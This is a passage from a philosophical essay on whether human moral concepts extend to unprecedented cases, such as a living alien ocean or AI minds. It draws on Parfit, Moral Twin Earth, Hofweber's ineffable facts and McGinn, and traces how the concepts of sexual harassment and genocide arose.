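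Even if there is no fact about whether the barrier kills, there may still be a fact about whether building it is wrong. An act can be wrong without being a killing, and the crew may have no word for what makes it wrong. To show that there is no fact about wrongness either, the sceptic would have to run the argument again for "wrong" itself.

### Quine's doubt and Parfit's reply

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar objection to using science fiction to study personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time. He thought that anyone who asks what being the same person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances assumes that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with".

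Derek Parfit (1984) quotes this remark in *Reasons and Persons* while discussing such a case. A machine records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, then destroys the body. A second machine, on Mars, builds an exact replica out of new matter. Years later, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart. He talks to his replica over an intercom, knowing that he himself will die within days. Did he survive his earlier trips, or did he die each time?

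Parfit grants that Quine's criticism might be justified if we had no reactions to such cases. But most of us have strong beliefs about them, and these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. Someone afraid to press the button is worried about whether she will wake up, not about English usage.

I think this is right about the traveller, but it helps less with the ocean. Few people have a firm belief about whether a walled-off bay of gel is still the same living thing. Those who feel that the barrier must be terrible may be picturing an animal cut in half, and that comparison is itself in dispute. Strong reactions can also be wrong, and Parfit himself goes on to argue that some of our beliefs about our own identity are false.

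In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a chapter of the same book, Parfit discusses a case closer to the barrier. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of a patient's brain. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests on these patients, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked which colour he sees, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit then imagines being able to divide and reunite his own mind at will. During a physics exam he divides it for ten minutes, works on a different calculation in each half, and reunites it to write up the better result.

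Parfit thinks "one divided mind" and "two minds" describe the same outcome, so whether the exam room held one mind or two for those ten minutes is not a real question. He holds a reductionist view, on which a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts, such as how her experiences and memories are connected. If he is right, explorers who knew how everything in the ocean was connected would learn nothing more by finding out whether the barrier had made it two.

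Parfit's view of the word itself is therefore not far from Quine's, but he still argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, whatever we say about identity. The crew could similarly ask which of the ocean's connections are worth preserving, rather than whether the ocean survives. They would have to give up the welfare sums that depend on how many subjects the ocean contains, because if "one subject" and "two subjects" describe the same outcome, switching descriptions can't double the planet's welfare.

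### Water before chemistry

A realist can reject the sceptic's starting point, that only people's use of a word settles where it applies. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ instead of H2O. Before chemistry, people on both planets would have used the word "water" in the same way, but it would have referred to XYZ there and H2O here, because those were the liquids that each group was dealing with. A traveller from Earth at that time who pointed at a lake of XYZ and said "water" would have been wrong, even though nobody yet knew enough to correct her.

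On this account, even Waismann's question about gold has a definite answer. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so a metal that gives off strange radiation is gold if its atoms have 79 protons. Shapiro and Roberts report the usual view that natural-kind terms, the words for divisions that exist in nature, are exempt from open texture. They don't take a side on the metaphysics behind this view, but they point out that such terms apply only where nature has the same divisions. Biology, they say, deals only with creatures on this planet, or at least with creatures that have similar evolutionary histories. The explorers can therefore be confident about what counts as water on the ocean's planet, but much less confident about what counts as an organism or a death.

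Some naturalist realists think moral words work in a similar way. Richard Boyd held that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. He suggested that this property is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. Things that nobody has yet called good may have this property, just as lakes that nobody had yet seen contained water.

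But a cluster of human needs doesn't obviously extend to a solitary ocean. A realist could instead propose a broader property, perhaps how well things go for any living system, but both properties are present in most of the cases from which people learned the word. Similarly, people gave the name "jade" to two different minerals before chemists told them apart, so the familiar samples had no single underlying nature for the word to refer to. "Harm" may be another such word, since pain, damage and thwarted purposes so often occur together on Earth. If some of these occur in the ocean without the others, studying what people have called harm may not show which of them makes something a harm.

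### Moral Twin Earth

Against Boyd and other realists who model "good" and "right" on natural-kind terms, Horgan and Timmons (1996) give a well-known argument, in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, that moral words do not work like "water" at all. They imagine another Twin Earth, called Moral Twin Earth, where people have a word "good" that plays the part ours does. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes them, these people normally act on their judgements about what is good and right, and treat these judgements as particularly important in deciding what to do. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. On Earth, they suppose, it is a property that a consequentialist theory describes, to do with producing the best results, while on Moral Twin Earth it is one that a Kantian theory describes, to do with duties that hold whatever the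 results.

If moral words worked like "water", the two groups would be talking about different things. An Earthling who said that lying to save a life was right and a Twin who said that it was not could both be speaking truly. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) contrasts this with the original case, in which we say that water is H2O and our twins say that it isn't. We don't feel that anyone disagrees about water, because the two groups mean different liquids, but we do feel that they disagree about the lie. Horgan and Timmons therefore conclude that a realist who adopts this theory of meaning has adopted relativism without intending to.

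One realist response is to distrust the feeling. Jorn Sonderholm tried in 2013 to debunk the intuitions behind the thought experiment, and Horgan and Timmons answered him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Another response is to explain the feeling as a reaction to a conflict about what to do. Suppose an Earthling and a Twin on the same ship have to decide whether to lower a probe. They can't both get their way, so they are in conflict even if their words refer to different properties. This explanation accounts for the disagreement but gives up the idea that at least one of them is mistaken about the ocean, which puts them in the same position as Eklund's communities with "ought" and "ought*".

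A realist who wants a mistake to be possible can say instead that both words refer to the same property, because that property best fits the practical role the words share. At least one group has then been wrong about which things have the property. This preserves the disagreement and allows the property to extend to unprecedented cases. The realist must still show that some property fits the role better than all its rivals, and a Kantian and a consequentialist will each say that the property they favor does.

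Moral Twin Earth doesn't help the sceptic much either. The two groups have always used "good" differently, so if they are still asking the same question, their past use of the word doesn't fix what the question is about. They share the role the word plays in deciding what to do. The explorers can therefore ask whether the barrier is wrong, in an ordinary sense of "wrong", even though nobody has faced such a case. But the argument gives less reason to think that thick concepts such as cruelty apply to the ocean, because their descriptive side depends much more on what people have applied them to.

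### Principles that agree until now

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a degree in philosophy, argues for a broader skepticism that he calls "moral indefinability". He thinks no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free from arbitrariness as we would like. He says he is only moderately confident in his specific claims.

His main reason is evolutionary. Ethics helped our ancestors coordinate by giving them intuitive responses to the kinds of situation they met, and these responses developed under many different and sometimes contradictory pressures. We therefore have no reason to expect principles built from them to give useful or even consistent answers about very different situations. He adds that many concepts in these principles, such as being alive, have open texture.

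Ngo's examples mostly concern scale. In ordinary life, people think that killing a child is terrible and that not having one is fine. But human extinction seems terrible whether it happens because everyone dies or because nobody has children. We can adjust our principles to fit both judgements, and there may be many ways of doing it that agree about everyday life. Choosing between them would then depend on considerations so remote from ordinary moral intuitions that we have no good reason to favour one. He accepts that a theory may have to leave some important questions unanswered, or endorse an imprecise claim while rejecting every way of making it precise. (He also doubts that asking what an idealised version of oneself would think is a way out, because there are many such versions.)

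The barrier fits this pattern. Two principles can both forbid killing but define it differently. One counts an act as killing if it stops a body from living, and the other if it permanently destroys the organisation that made a living thing what it was. When a dog dies, both happen, so even a lifetime of experience with dogs gives no reason to prefer either principle. The barrier permanently destroys the organisation without stopping any body from living, so only the second principle forbids it.

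Still, two principles can fit the familiar cases equally well without being equally good. When scientific theories fit the same data, scientists prefer those that explain more with less. A moralist can ask why it is bad to kill a dog, and if the best explanation mentions what the dog would have gone on to experience, neither principle has identified what matters. Ngo can reply that explanatory virtues are themselves things we want from a theory, and that in ethics they conflict with our judgements about cases. He is clearly right that they conflict in cases involving large populations. Whether they always will depends partly on whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes, which he suspects is the underlying disagreement. If moral claims are more like tastes, we have less reason to expect a simple theory of them, just as we don't expect one of which foods a person enjoys.

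Every available extension may also be wrong, because they all keep an assumption that must be given up. Shapiro and Roberts discuss an example that Waismann took from physics. Before 1905, physicists assumed that two events were either simultaneous or not. Einstein showed that two events may be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, so a full answer has to mention the frame. No one could have discovered this by voting on whether to call some puzzling pair of events "simultaneous". If the question about the barrier is incomplete in a similar way, deciding whether to call it killing would settle how the crew talk without supplying the missing concept.

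### Do edge cases matter less?

In an essay on how AI systems might extend human concepts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a reason not to worry too much about such cases. He says that as it becomes less clear how to apply a concept, the question can also start to seem less important. Suppose you value life and come across a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a grid that follows simple rules and copies itself. There may be no answer to whether it is alive, so perhaps you should care less about the question. Or it may count as alive, but the features that make it a marginal case also give it less of what you value in life.

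That seems plausible for the automaton. It copies itself, but it has no body to maintain and presumably feels nothing, and someone who values living things probably values them for more than their ability to copy themselves. Carlsmith claims only that this often happens. He also thinks some hard cases, such as what counts as manipulation, have very high stakes.

How far something is from the standard examples of a word tells us how much it matters only if the features it lacks are the ones that made the standard examples matter. In Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, an aeroplane is a more doubtful vehicle than a car, but landing one among the picnickers would be much worse than driving a car past them. Similarly, doubt about whether Waismann's gigantic creature is a cat would not reassure the people living next to it.

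The ocean is an unusual living thing because it has no offspring, no separate individuals and no nerves. Having no offspring doesn't make a person's life matter less, so it is hard to see why it should count against the ocean. The absence of individuals makes the ocean's welfare hard to count, but not necessarily small. The lack of nerves is the best reason to care less, since every creature we know to have feelings has nerves. But that is evidence about whether the ocean feels anything, and it would be equally strong if the word "alive" clearly applied to the ocean.

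## Could some moral facts be beyond human thought?

People endured sexual harassment long before anyone had the concept, but nothing about the human mind prevented them from forming it. The explorers might also lack the concept they need for the ocean only for now, or it might be one that no human could ever have, much as no squirrel could have the concept of a mortgage. They couldn't easily tell which was true, since the concept is absent either way. But it makes sense to search for a concept only if the searchers could come to have it.

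Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, defines the more extreme possibility, an ineffable fact, as one that humans can't in principle represent in thought or language. Knowing something requires both representing it and having good enough evidence for it. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but only the evidence is missing, because anyone can ask the question. Humans can't even ask about an ineffable fact. Hofweber doesn't count facts that are merely too big, such as what everybody's phone number is, since a person with more time and memory could represent them. A fact that is ineffable for humans might still be easy for aliens or gods to represent.

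### Squirrels and coincidences

We can't give an example of a fact that is ineffable for us, but Hofweber points out that we can give examples for other creatures. The squirrel outside his office window can't represent the fact that social media are central to present-day marketing, and simpler creatures can probably represent even less. We can imagine beings who stand to us as we stand to the squirrel. Even if none exist, we have no good reason to think that our ability to represent facts is the greatest possible.

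Hofweber also argues that it would be a coincidence if humans could represent every fact, since which facts there are doesn't in general depend on us. Idealists, who think that reality depends in some way on minds, could offer an explanation, but few philosophers are idealists. Without an explanation, Hofweber says, we should expect there to be some facts that humans can't represent.

One objection to the ladder is that some abilities have a threshold. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps creatures with a language like ours can likewise build any concept, and cleverer beings would only do it faster. That would also explain the coincidence. But a person could carry out an alien's program by hand without understanding what it was about, so a threshold for computing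 doesn't show that there is one for understanding. Hofweber calls his reasons good but not conclusive, and notes that the arguments depend on an implicit assumption that he examines elsewhere.

### Davidson on languages we could not translate

Donald Davidson's 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* gives the best-known argument against supposing that other minds could think in ways wholly closed to us. People who believe in radically different conceptual schemes think another culture or species might organise experience so differently that we could not put its statements into our words. Davidson associated schemes with languages, so a radically different scheme would be a language we couldn't translate. He asked what would make it a language at all. A natural answer is that its sentences are mostly true, although we can't translate them. But to say what it takes for a foreign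 sentence to be true, we translate it. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thought that without translation we can't understand what truth in that language would be.

He thought that partial failures of translation don't produce a clear case either. To interpret a speaker, we have to assume she agrees with us about most things. When she then says something odd, we can attribute it to a strange belief as easily as to a strange concept.

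If Davidson is right, it is doubtful that Hofweber's superior aliens could have true thoughts that humans could never express. Davidson would ask what entitles us to call these true, or even to call them thoughts. Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could not understand much of what other adults know. If one of them reasoned as Davidson does, he would conclude that nobody could have concepts beyond his own, and he would be wrong.

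This reply seems good to me because it shows that a limit on whom we can interpret need not be a limit on what others can think. A Davidsonian could object that we describe the nine-year-olds from outside, using concepts we have, and that nobody can describe us that way. But the nine-year-olds could make the same claim about themselves. The coincidence argument also doesn't require superior speakers, since there could be ineffable facts that nobody anywhere represents.

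Davidson's argument doesn't count against concepts that people merely lack for now. Isaac Newton had no word for quantum spin, but he could have learned one. The wiser visitor who has a word for what matters in the ocean is more like a physicist talking to Newton than like an untranslatable alien, because she and the crew agree about the weather, the probe and the gel. If several visitors who had never met applied the word to the same probes, the crew would have decent evidence that it stood for something, even before they could use it themselves.

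### Integers in a world of fractions

If there are ineffable facts, it is puzzling that we never seem to encounter them. Hofweber imagines a creature that can represent only things whose English names begin with the letter b. It would constantly see things it had no concept for and ask scientific questions whose answers it couldn't state, which doesn't seem to happen in human inquiry.

He explains this with a mathematical model. Suppose that the integers (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...) can think. They have a concept of each integer, concepts of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and some basic logical concepts. They can ask what 2 + 2 or 8 − 10 is, and the answer is always another integer, so the integers are said to be closed under these operations. Now suppose that their world contains all the rational numbers, which include fractions. Infinitely many fractions lie between any two integers,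 but no sum, difference or product of integers is one of them. The integers lack the concept of division, which would take them outside their system, so they believe that only integers exist.

In this model the integers form a sub-algebra of the rationals, a smaller domain with fewer operations, none of which leads out of it. Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts humans can represent are similarly closed under relations such as causing and explaining, so if we can ask why something happened, we can at least state the answer. If so, ineffable facts give us no reason for humility about local questions, such as why a car won't start, but they do give us one about reality as a whole, for instance whether everything is material. On that kind of question we could be mistaken in the same way as a thinker who could represent only integers and found it obvious that everything is an integer.

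But the integers can also get a simple sum wrong. If their logical concepts include "there is", they can ask which number, doubled, gives 1. They try 0 and 1, get 0 and 2, and answer "none". They can even support this answer with a proof, since twice any number is even and 1 is odd. The proof is sound for integers, but their world also contains a half. They won't feel that they have reached the limits of their minds, because they asked a clear question and got a clear answer.

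A missing moral concept could mislead people in the same way. Suppose the crew check the probe for the harms they know, find none, and conclude that nothing about it makes it wrong. Although this conclusion concerns a single probe, it covers every feature the probe has, including any that the crew have no concept for. The claim that the probe causes pain, by contrast, is about a feature they can identify. The limits of human thought could therefore matter for an ordinary judgement that something is not wrong.

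Hofweber's hypothesis seems to rule out moral facts beyond human thought. If probing is wrong, the crew can represent that fact, since they have the concept "wrong". If, whenever we can represent a fact, we can also represent what explains it, then the crew could also represent why probing is wrong, and they would lack the missing concept only for now. But the main evidence for that assumption is that we never seem to meet a question whose answer we can't state. This is fair evidence in science, where an event with an inexpressible cause would leave an obvious gap in our explanations. A wrong that nobody recognises leaves no such gap, because the crew won't ask why probing is wrong if they have concluded that it isn't.

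The model also makes the line between missing and impossible concepts look less sharp. When the integers ask which number, doubled, gives 1, they have already described a half. If one of them suspected that the description fitted something, it could describe every other fraction *p*/*q* in the same way, as the number that gives *p* when multiplied by *q*. It could also work out how to add fractions using only integer operations, since *a*/*b* + *c*/*d* = (*ad* + *bc*)/*bd*. Mathematicians construct the rational numbers from the integers in much this way. So if the integers' logic is rich enough to form such descriptions, the fractions are not ineffable for them. Hofweber could give them a poorer logic, but then they would be less like us.

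### Would any ineffable facts be moral ones?

Hofweber is not writing about ethics, and he explicitly sets expressivism aside. Whether his arguments carry over depends on what moral judgements are.

If robust realism is true, there is no obvious reason why human concepts should be able to capture every moral fact. One might reply that moral facts are special because they are supposed to guide action, and a fact that nobody could grasp can't guide anyone. If a dog chews up a signed will, the heirs lose something that the dog can't represent, but nobody thinks the dog has acted wrongly. People who hurt an alien in a way that no human could understand might be similarly innocent.

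This shows that ineffable harms are easier to make sense of than ineffable duties, since the heirs' loss is real whether or not the dog is to blame. A duty can also be simple even when the reason for it is not. A dog can learn to leave the papers on the desk alone, and "don't lower the probe" is a clear instruction even if no human could understand the reason for it.

A constructivist has an answer to the coincidence argument. If moral truths follow from the practical standpoint, they can't lie wholly beyond it, and this provides the explanation Hofweber said was missing. This answer works best if the standpoint is human. If it belongs to rational agents as such, humans might be too limited to work out everything that follows from it.

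Even if moral truths follow from a human standpoint, some may be beyond human thought, because moral conclusions also depend on other facts. Suppose I am committed to the principle that I should not destroy what another being most depends on. If the ocean most depends on something humans can't represent, then a moral truth about the ocean follows from my own standpoint, but I can't state it in full. A constructivist could insist that only facts I could come to grasp count as part of my standpoint. But that fits poorly with ordinary cases, in which a doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug has done something she would object to by her own standards, whether or not she knows about it.

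An expressivist doesn't think of the missing item as a fact, so Hofweber's question doesn't arise in the same form. But the comparison with squirrels still has some force, because a squirrel presumably can't feel indignation at a broken promise, and there may be attitudes that humans can't have either.

### McGinn's limits and the place of ethics

The British philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that we notice the limits of our minds all the time, unlike Hofweber's integers. His *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) argues that consciousness, free will and several other topics puzzle us because the human mind, like any evolved organ, is good at some tasks and bad at others. He calls a question a "mystery" for a type of creature if its mind can't reach the answer, although there is nothing supernatural about the subject. He imagines intelligent beings who can't form the idea of a gap inside an object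 and who wonder how things can be squeezed and cut up. The answer is simple atomic theory, but they will never find it, and the question feels to them like a deep philosophical problem.

If our moral limits were like this, we would expect to find moral questions that clever people have failed to answer for centuries. Such questions exist, but they might be hard for other reasons, so we can't infer much from them. The philosopher Diana Pérez argues that McGinn's case for permanent limits is inconclusive even for the subject he applies it to, especially the part that rests on the mind's division into specialised modules.

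McGinn doesn't clearly say whether ethics falls within the limits of human understanding. In the 1993 book, he puts ethical and political questions in a separate class, "issues", which people may dispute and which no scientific theory is suited to answer. He also mentions rational ethics alongside logic and mathematics as an area of human knowledge, and leaves open whether his thesis extends beyond the problems he discusses. In a separate chapter on ethical knowledge, he argues that ethical truths are innate and that we know them independently of experience. This puts ethics on a par with logic and mathematics and comes close to exempting it from the limits. In *Is Philosophy Ethically Limited?*, however, he writes that he sees no reason to distinguish ethics from other branches of philosophy in its methods, which makes an exemption harder to defend. His post *Cognitive Closure Generalized*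 lists ten kinds of human limitation. None is moral, though one is emotional and covers our frequent failure to feel compassion when we should.

Innate moral knowledge would not help the explorers much anyway. McGinn suggests that our moral sensibility is a by-product of folk psychology, the everyday understanding of minds that lets us deal with one another. A moral sense with that origin may be reliable about people but poor at judging an ocean. McGinn similarly says that the human capacity for learning languages is biased against certain possible languages.

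His guess about how human reason works suggests what the bias might be. He conjectures that we understand a subject well when we can break it down into basic elements and state the rules for combining them, as we do in geometry and grammar. He doesn't apply this to ethics, but much moral reasoning works this way. We identify the individuals, work out how each of them fares and then combine the results. We can't count the ocean's individuals, and it might be hard for us to judge because it doesn't divide into the right sort of elements.

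### Alien harms

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give a more specific example of what might be beyond our moral understanding. They imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, and trains her until her goals are safe and useful. They list ten ways this would probably wrong her, including deceiving her, confining her and making her suffer. They say the company would also have to show that it had answered every other serious objection. That would be very hard, because the company could not check for any objections that are beyond human understanding.

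Emma might be immune to some harms that affect people, but she might also be vulnerable to what Bradley and Saad call alien harms, "harms of a sort that we cannot undergo or imagine undergoing". Her training is so unlike a human upbringing that we might lose the ability to imagine her experiences. Bradley and Saad explain the idea with Nagel's example of the bat. Bats find their way by echoes, and we can accept that they have experiences radically unlike ours without being able to imagine them. In the same way, we can make sense of forms of suffering that humans cannot undergo. The ocean, which did not develop from a human brain, seems more likely than Emma to undergo alien harms, if it can be harmed at all.

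But the comparison with bats mainly supports the possibility of unfamiliar suffering, and we already have the concept of suffering. If the crew learned that each probe caused the ocean an agony unlike anything a human could feel, they would know enough to stop, even though they couldn't imagine the agony. We would need a new moral concept only if a victim were badly off in a way that we don't recognise as being badly off.

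There is some reason to expect harms of that sort too. Many people think that a man whose friends secretly despise him is badly off even if he never finds out. This can happen to him because he has beliefs about his friends, and it couldn't happen to an oyster. A creature with beliefs can be deceived, and a creature that makes plans can have them frustrated. A being with some capacity that we lack might be open to a harm that depends on it. This argument extrapolates from a few capacities in one family of animals, and someone who thinks that only feelings matter will reject the example of the despised man. Still, it supports the possibility of harms we have no concept of better than the bat example does.

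Being unimaginable is also different from being ineffable. McGinn's post discusses Bertrand Russell's principle that we can understand a proposition only if we are directly acquainted with everything it is about. Read strictly, this implies that people born blind can't understand any statement about red, and that humans can't understand any statement about alien suffering. That seems too strong. People born blind may be missing something about red, but they can still think about it. They know that ripe tomatoes are red, and that red looks more like orange than like green.

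Bradley and Saad mention alien benefits only in a footnote, where they call them underexplored and set them aside for brevity. But the probe might be doing the ocean some good that we can't imagine, so the mere possibility of alien harms doesn't show that the crew should stop. How to act on a harm that one can't describe is a further problem. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines beings with achievements and relationships that humans can't conceive of. He compares our ignorance of them to a sea turtle's ignorance of cryptocurrency, and adds that "we can't even feel their absence from our lives".

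### Ethics at everyday speeds

Schwitzgebel ends the same paper with a more general reason for doubt. Our ethical thinking developed when we knew of only one species with sophisticated language and culture, with one life per body. He compares it to physics built for middle-sized objects at ordinary speeds, which might fail catastrophically at cosmic or microscopic scales, and to medicine based on mammals, which might fail on an alien species. Familiar ethical thinking, he argues, "might fail just as badly" when we first encounter AI systems with radically different forms of existence. The same reasoning seems to apply equally to aliens.

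The physics shows how a theory can work almost perfectly in familiar cases but fail in unfamiliar ones. If two trains approach each other at 50 metres per second each, we would expect a passenger on one to see the other coming at 100. According to the theory of relativity, speeds *u* and *v* combine to give (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. For the trains, the difference is about three parts in a hundred trillion, which nobody could have discovered by watching them. But if two spacecraft approach each other at half the speed of light each, simple addition gives the full speed of light, while relativity gives four-fifths of it.

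Something similar could happen in ethics because morally important features tend to occur together on Earth. Schwitzgebel points out that humans seem to surpass other animals in the richness of their feelings, in rationality and in what they achieve, so we have never had to decide which of these matters most to a species' moral status. A being capable of intense pleasure but hardly any rational choice would force us to decide. Not every unfamiliar being would require a new concept, though. Schwitzgebel also describes an AI that experiences a thousand years in a single day. An ordinary prison sentence would make no sense for it, but a court could count experienced time instead.

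The comparison has an important weakness. When the old physics fails, instruments give readings that it can't explain, whoever is looking at them. It is less clear what would reveal that our ethics had failed. If we mistreated aliens who could talk, they might complain, and we could learn from that. The ocean can't complain in any way we would recognise, so our ethics could be badly wrong about it without producing any anomalous results.

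If the comparison with physics holds, it is a reason to think that we lack some moral concepts now, but not that any are permanently beyond us. Physicists did come to understand relativity, strange as it was. Schwitzgebel hopes that ethics will adapt too, and expects that present values may one day look as quaint as Aristotle's physics does now.

### Believing in harms nobody can describe

People often have good reason to think that something exists before they know what it is, and this could be true of a harm. In the 1860s Gregor Mendel inferred from the patterns in his pea plants that parents pass on hereditary factors, though he had no idea what the factors were. He could refer to them as whatever produced those patterns. The crew could similarly speak of whatever the ocean is protecting when it closes up around the probe.

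Mendel, however, had evidence from his pea plants. A description of this kind can also fail to fit anything, as chemists discovered about phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. The general arguments, from simpler creatures and from the way new capacities bring new vulnerabilities, give us some reason to think that there could be harms for which we have no concept, but they don't show that this probe inflicts one. The crew would need evidence about the ocean, such as a sustained effort on its part to prevent or repair something that looks harmless to them.

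The crew also needn't distrust every negative verdict equally. Someone who knows only the integers would say that no number gives 1 when doubled, and that no number gives 1 when multiplied by 0. The second claim remains true once fractions are included, because it follows from general rules of arithmetic that fractions also obey. The first claim relied on every number being either even or odd, which is true only of the integers.

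Some moral verdicts are more like the second answer. We say that nobody wrongs a pebble by splitting it, because nothing can go better or worse for a pebble. If that is true, discovering new kinds of harm wouldn't change the verdict. The crew's verdict on the probe is more like the first answer, because they reached it by going through the harms they knew. To rule out unknown harms as well, they would have to show that nothing can go better or worse for the ocean.

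## How have new moral concepts arisen?

Several everyday moral concepts, such as sexual harassment, genocide and brain death, are less than a century old, and we know roughly who introduced them and why. In each case, people faced something their existing vocabulary was poorly suited to, and some of them worked out a way of talking about it that courts, governments or hospitals later adopted. Explorers who suspect they lack a concept for the ocean might hope to form one the same way, but whether they could depends on what these earlier groups had to work with.

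### Sexual harassment

In the early 1970s Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. The stress of fending off his sexual advances made her physically ill. Time reports that Cornell refused her request for a transfer. She resigned and claimed unemployment benefits, but New York State rejected the claim on the grounds that her reasons for leaving were "personal".

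*How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) describes a Cornell course on women and work that Lin Farley, a former journalist, was teaching in the autumn of 1974. Her students had little to read, so the women in the class talked about their own jobs. Each had left or lost at least one because of how men behaved towards her. When Wood came to Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, her story matched theirs. Sauvigné recalled that none of them had ever told anyone.

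Farley took her method, consciousness-raising, from the women's movement. Sarachild, in *Consciousness-Raising*, traces it to New York Radical Women, a group that took it up around 1967. One member wanted to study the literature on biological differences between men and women. Sarachild objected that for every study the group quoted, its opponents would find another. The group decided to begin with its members' experience of childhood, jobs and motherhood, and to test the claims in books against it. Sarachild (1968), in *A Program for Feminist Consciousness Raising*, expected shared feelings to lead to theory, theory to action, and feelings about the action to new theory.

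The Cornell group planned a public meeting, or speak-out, and needed a name for its subject. They could have called it "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" or "sexual exploitation on the job". According to a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller, they preferred "sexual harassment" because it covered a range of persistent behaviour, subtle and unsubtle. Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975) used the term in a press release of 3 April, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*. This is one of its earliest uses in print, though the title shows that they had not quite settled on it. On 4 May, 275 women came to the speak-out and about twenty testified.

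Court records describe treatment that women had previously found hard to put into words. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts ruled on claims by women who had refused a boss's advances or suffered similar treatment. Employers called these grievances personal or a matter of bad manners, and five of the six courts agreed that the law against sex discrimination did not apply. Appeal courts began to reverse these rulings in 1977, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that sexual harassment broke the law.

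Naming sexual harassment also made it easier to see how common it was. In August 1976 a group in Massachusetts surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organisations. Every one that replied had taken calls about sexual coercion at work, but none had a programme to help the callers. About 40 per cent of women reported harassment in government surveys of federal employees between 1980 and 1994.

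Still, women could say a good deal before they had the term. The first of the six rulings came in August 1974, before Farley's course began. Three of the six plaintiffs were Black women, and Baker argues that their knowledge of race discrimination helped them recognise sexual demands at work as discrimination too. In the press release, Wood also used familiar terms, comparing pinching, leering and immoral proposals to poor lighting and insufficient ventilation, as conditions that no worker should have to tolerate. She knew that her boss had wronged her, but neither she nor the officials who heard her claim had an established category that connected his behaviour with what other women's bosses had done.

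The concept of sexual harassment kept changing after it had a name. The early lawsuits mostly concerned bosses who demanded sex in return for a job or a promotion. But women in construction and coal mining faced hostility from male co-workers who wanted them gone. In 1977 a Kentucky miner, Frieda Myers, won a $2,000 settlement after her co-workers stripped and greased her. Women like her pressed to broaden the definition to cover hostile working environments, and federal guidelines soon included them.

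### The harm of a missing concept

The philosopher Miranda Fricker used Wood's case in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* to explain how the lack of a concept can itself be an injustice to someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes two ways she thinks people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than he should. In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in society's shared means of interpretation puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her own experience.

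Not every gap in our shared concepts is an injustice. According to *Children and Marginalization* (Bartlett, 2022), Fricker thinks unjust gaps exist because society has marginalised the victims, so their experiences never entered the common stock of concepts. Women in the 1960s had little part in law, journalism or scholarship, where people develop many of those concepts. Fricker contrasts this with a patient whose illness medicine does not yet understand. He can't make sense of what is happening to him either, but he may simply be unlucky. She also notes that the harasser lacked the concept just as his victim did, but the gap benefited him rather than harming him.

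People who lack a concept for what they are going through can be harmed by what they come to believe about themselves. In the late 1960s, Wendy Sanford was miserable after giving birth, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. After 45 minutes in a women's group, she recognised what we call postnatal depression and saw that it was not a personal failing. Doctors had written about depression after childbirth since the nineteenth century, so the concept already existed but had not reached her.

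Some critics think Fricker makes the victims sound more confused than they were. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses groups that have developed their own ways of interpreting their experience, which the rest of society does not share. This fits the events after the speak-out quite well. By the summer of 1975 the women in Ithaca could explain what had happened to them, but for another two years most judges could not, or would not, follow the explanation. The fit is less clear for the years before. Farley's students had each treated their experience as a private matter, which suggests that they too lacked at least some of the means to interpret it.

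### Genocide

In a radio broadcast in August 1941, Winston Churchill said of German mass killings in the Soviet Union, "We are in the presence of a crime without a name." The words "murder" and "massacre" applied, but they describe the killing of individuals and leave out the aim of destroying a people.

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin had been looking for years for a way to describe the destruction of a group as a crime. He later recalled asking a professor in the 1920s why no court could try Talaat Pasha, one of the Ottoman ministers responsible for killing the Armenians. The professor replied that if a farmer kills his own chickens, that is his business. States were sovereign, and what they did to their own people was no concern of international law. In 1933 Lemkin proposed two new international crimes, "barbarity" for the destruction of groups and "vandalism" for the destruction of their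 culture, but the proposal was not adopted.

Raphael Lemkin fled Poland after the German invasion, lost most of his family, and began collecting Germany's decrees for the countries it occupied. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) he introduced the word "genocide", from the Greek *genos* (race or people) and the Latin *-cide* (killing). (The philosopher Matthew Congdon dates the coining to 1942.) Lemkin meant a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, with the aim of annihilating the group. The plan might include mass killing, but also starvation rations, measures to lower the birth rate, and closing schools. His concept lets readers see the many different injustices in the separate decrees as parts of one crime.

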